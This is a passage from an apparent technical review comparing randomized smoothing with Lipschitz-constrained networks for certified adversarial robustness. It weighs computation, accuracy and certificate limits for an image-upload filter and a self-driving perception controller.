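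In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report better results for a hybrid with randomness inside the network. However, their argument has a gap. They show that each block can at most double a distance, then apply the same limit to a whole stack of blocks, even though two blocks can quadruple a distance and ten can multiply it by 1,024. Their ImageNet comparison is also hard to believe because it gives an older constrained network 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, higher than LipNeXt's accuracy without any attack.

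### Whether a guarantee has to cost capability

Smoothing is the best evidence that a classifier can have a guarantee without losing capability. A developer can certify the most accurate classifier available without changing it, so ordinary progress in AI also improves the certificates. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT-large accounted for nearly all of a 22-point gain in certified accuracy and required no new theory. Developers of constrained networks can't use such models and have to find every improvement within a restricted design.

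Critics reply that smoothing only shifts the computing burden to inference. Brau and colleagues consider the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using it. Cullen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of certificates, defend smoothing's computing demands. The noisy copies are independent, so any number of GPUs can process them at once, and each GPU needs only enough memory for the model. Splitting 10,000 calls across GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time, though early stopping does.

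A second objection to smoothing is that the certificate covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original, and the smoothed classifier becomes less accurate as the noise increases. Sun and colleagues blame the use of one noise level for all images, and add a second network that picks a level for each. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 by a relative 9% to 17% over the earlier cascade. In the full results given earlier, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better than both. A stronger defence is that constrained networks lose more accuracy. LipNeXt, for example, scores 57.0% on clean images. The owner of a smoothed model can also still use the original where no certificate is needed.

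Noise still lowers ordinary accuracy, even with better models. At σ = 0.25, smoothing lowered it by about 7 points for ResNet-50 and about 6 for BEiT-large.

The third objection is that a certificate does not prove the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues stress that a radius is only the distance to the nearest change of class. If an attacker has already altered the input, that change of class might be back to the right answer. Brau and colleagues accept that their own networks have the same limitation, because certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at run time.

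Defenders can answer that partial protection is still protection. Cullen and colleagues agree, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead owners to neglect other defences. That is a reason to describe certificates carefully with either approach.

Smoothing shows that a developer can prove stability under small input changes without restricting the model's design, though it takes more computation and loses some accuracy. This is little evidence that good behaviour would be as easy to prove. Smoothing works because small input changes have a measurable size and noise can hide them, but "harmful" or "dishonest" behaviour has no comparable measure.

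### An image filter that can wait seconds

Suppose a website screens uploaded photographs with an existing classifier, can wait several seconds for each, and wants protection against alterations of ℓ₂ size up to 0.25. Smoothing is the better choice if a diffusion model for such photographs exists.

With σ = 0.25, the filter has to establish that the top class gets more than 84.1% of the vote. A confidence sequence can do this with 57 unanimous votes. The diffusion pipeline probably takes 1.5 seconds per batch of 32, so one batch to choose the class and two to certify it would take about 4.5 seconds. Images with closer votes take longer, so the filter needs a limit after which it sends the image to a person.

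An image needs a clean radius of at least 0.5 to be sure of passing after an attack of size 0.25. On ImageNet, 71.1% of images meet that threshold and are classified correctly, so the website should plan for a substantial review queue. Because uploaders choose their own images, the website can't rely on proxy certificates that hold only on average. It should also keep the radii private, because Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use them to guide a search. An ℓ₂ certificate of this size doesn't cover rotating the picture or pasting something over it.

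A filter that must run faster could keep the classifier and add a detector. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, reject inputs whose lead is suspiciously small. On a standard ResNet-50, one of their detectors took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image, caught 99.7% of attacks of size up to 0.1 and rejected 9.4% of clean images. They describe 63.8% of the attacks as both caught and formally certified. But the website never sees the clean original, which is needed to check whether the proof applies, so in operation the detector is an empirical defence.

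### A controller that must answer in milliseconds

Zhang and colleagues put the time limit for perception in a self-driving car at tens of milliseconds. On their GPU, smoothing took 3.8 seconds for 576 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, or about 6.5 milliseconds per copy. A limit of 20 milliseconds leaves time for only three copies, but at α = 0.001 smoothing needs at least ten copies to certify any radius, even if the vote is unanimous. More GPUs would help in a data centre but are hard to fit in a vehicle.

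Of the two, only the constrained network fits, because it returns its class and radius together. It works best when the controller has to distinguish only a few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters, trained without extra data, reaches 81.5% accuracy and 71.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Constrained designs also exist for labelling every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) adapts DeepLabV3, a standard network for that task.

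At those rates, the controller would often have no certificate, so it needs a safe response, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. It also needs other protection against stickers on road signs, because they change the image by an ℓ₂ distance far larger than these radii.

If the controller reads a dozen sensor values instead of an image, a small network may be enough. An exact solver can then check whole ranges of inputs before deployment, which adds no delay at run time.
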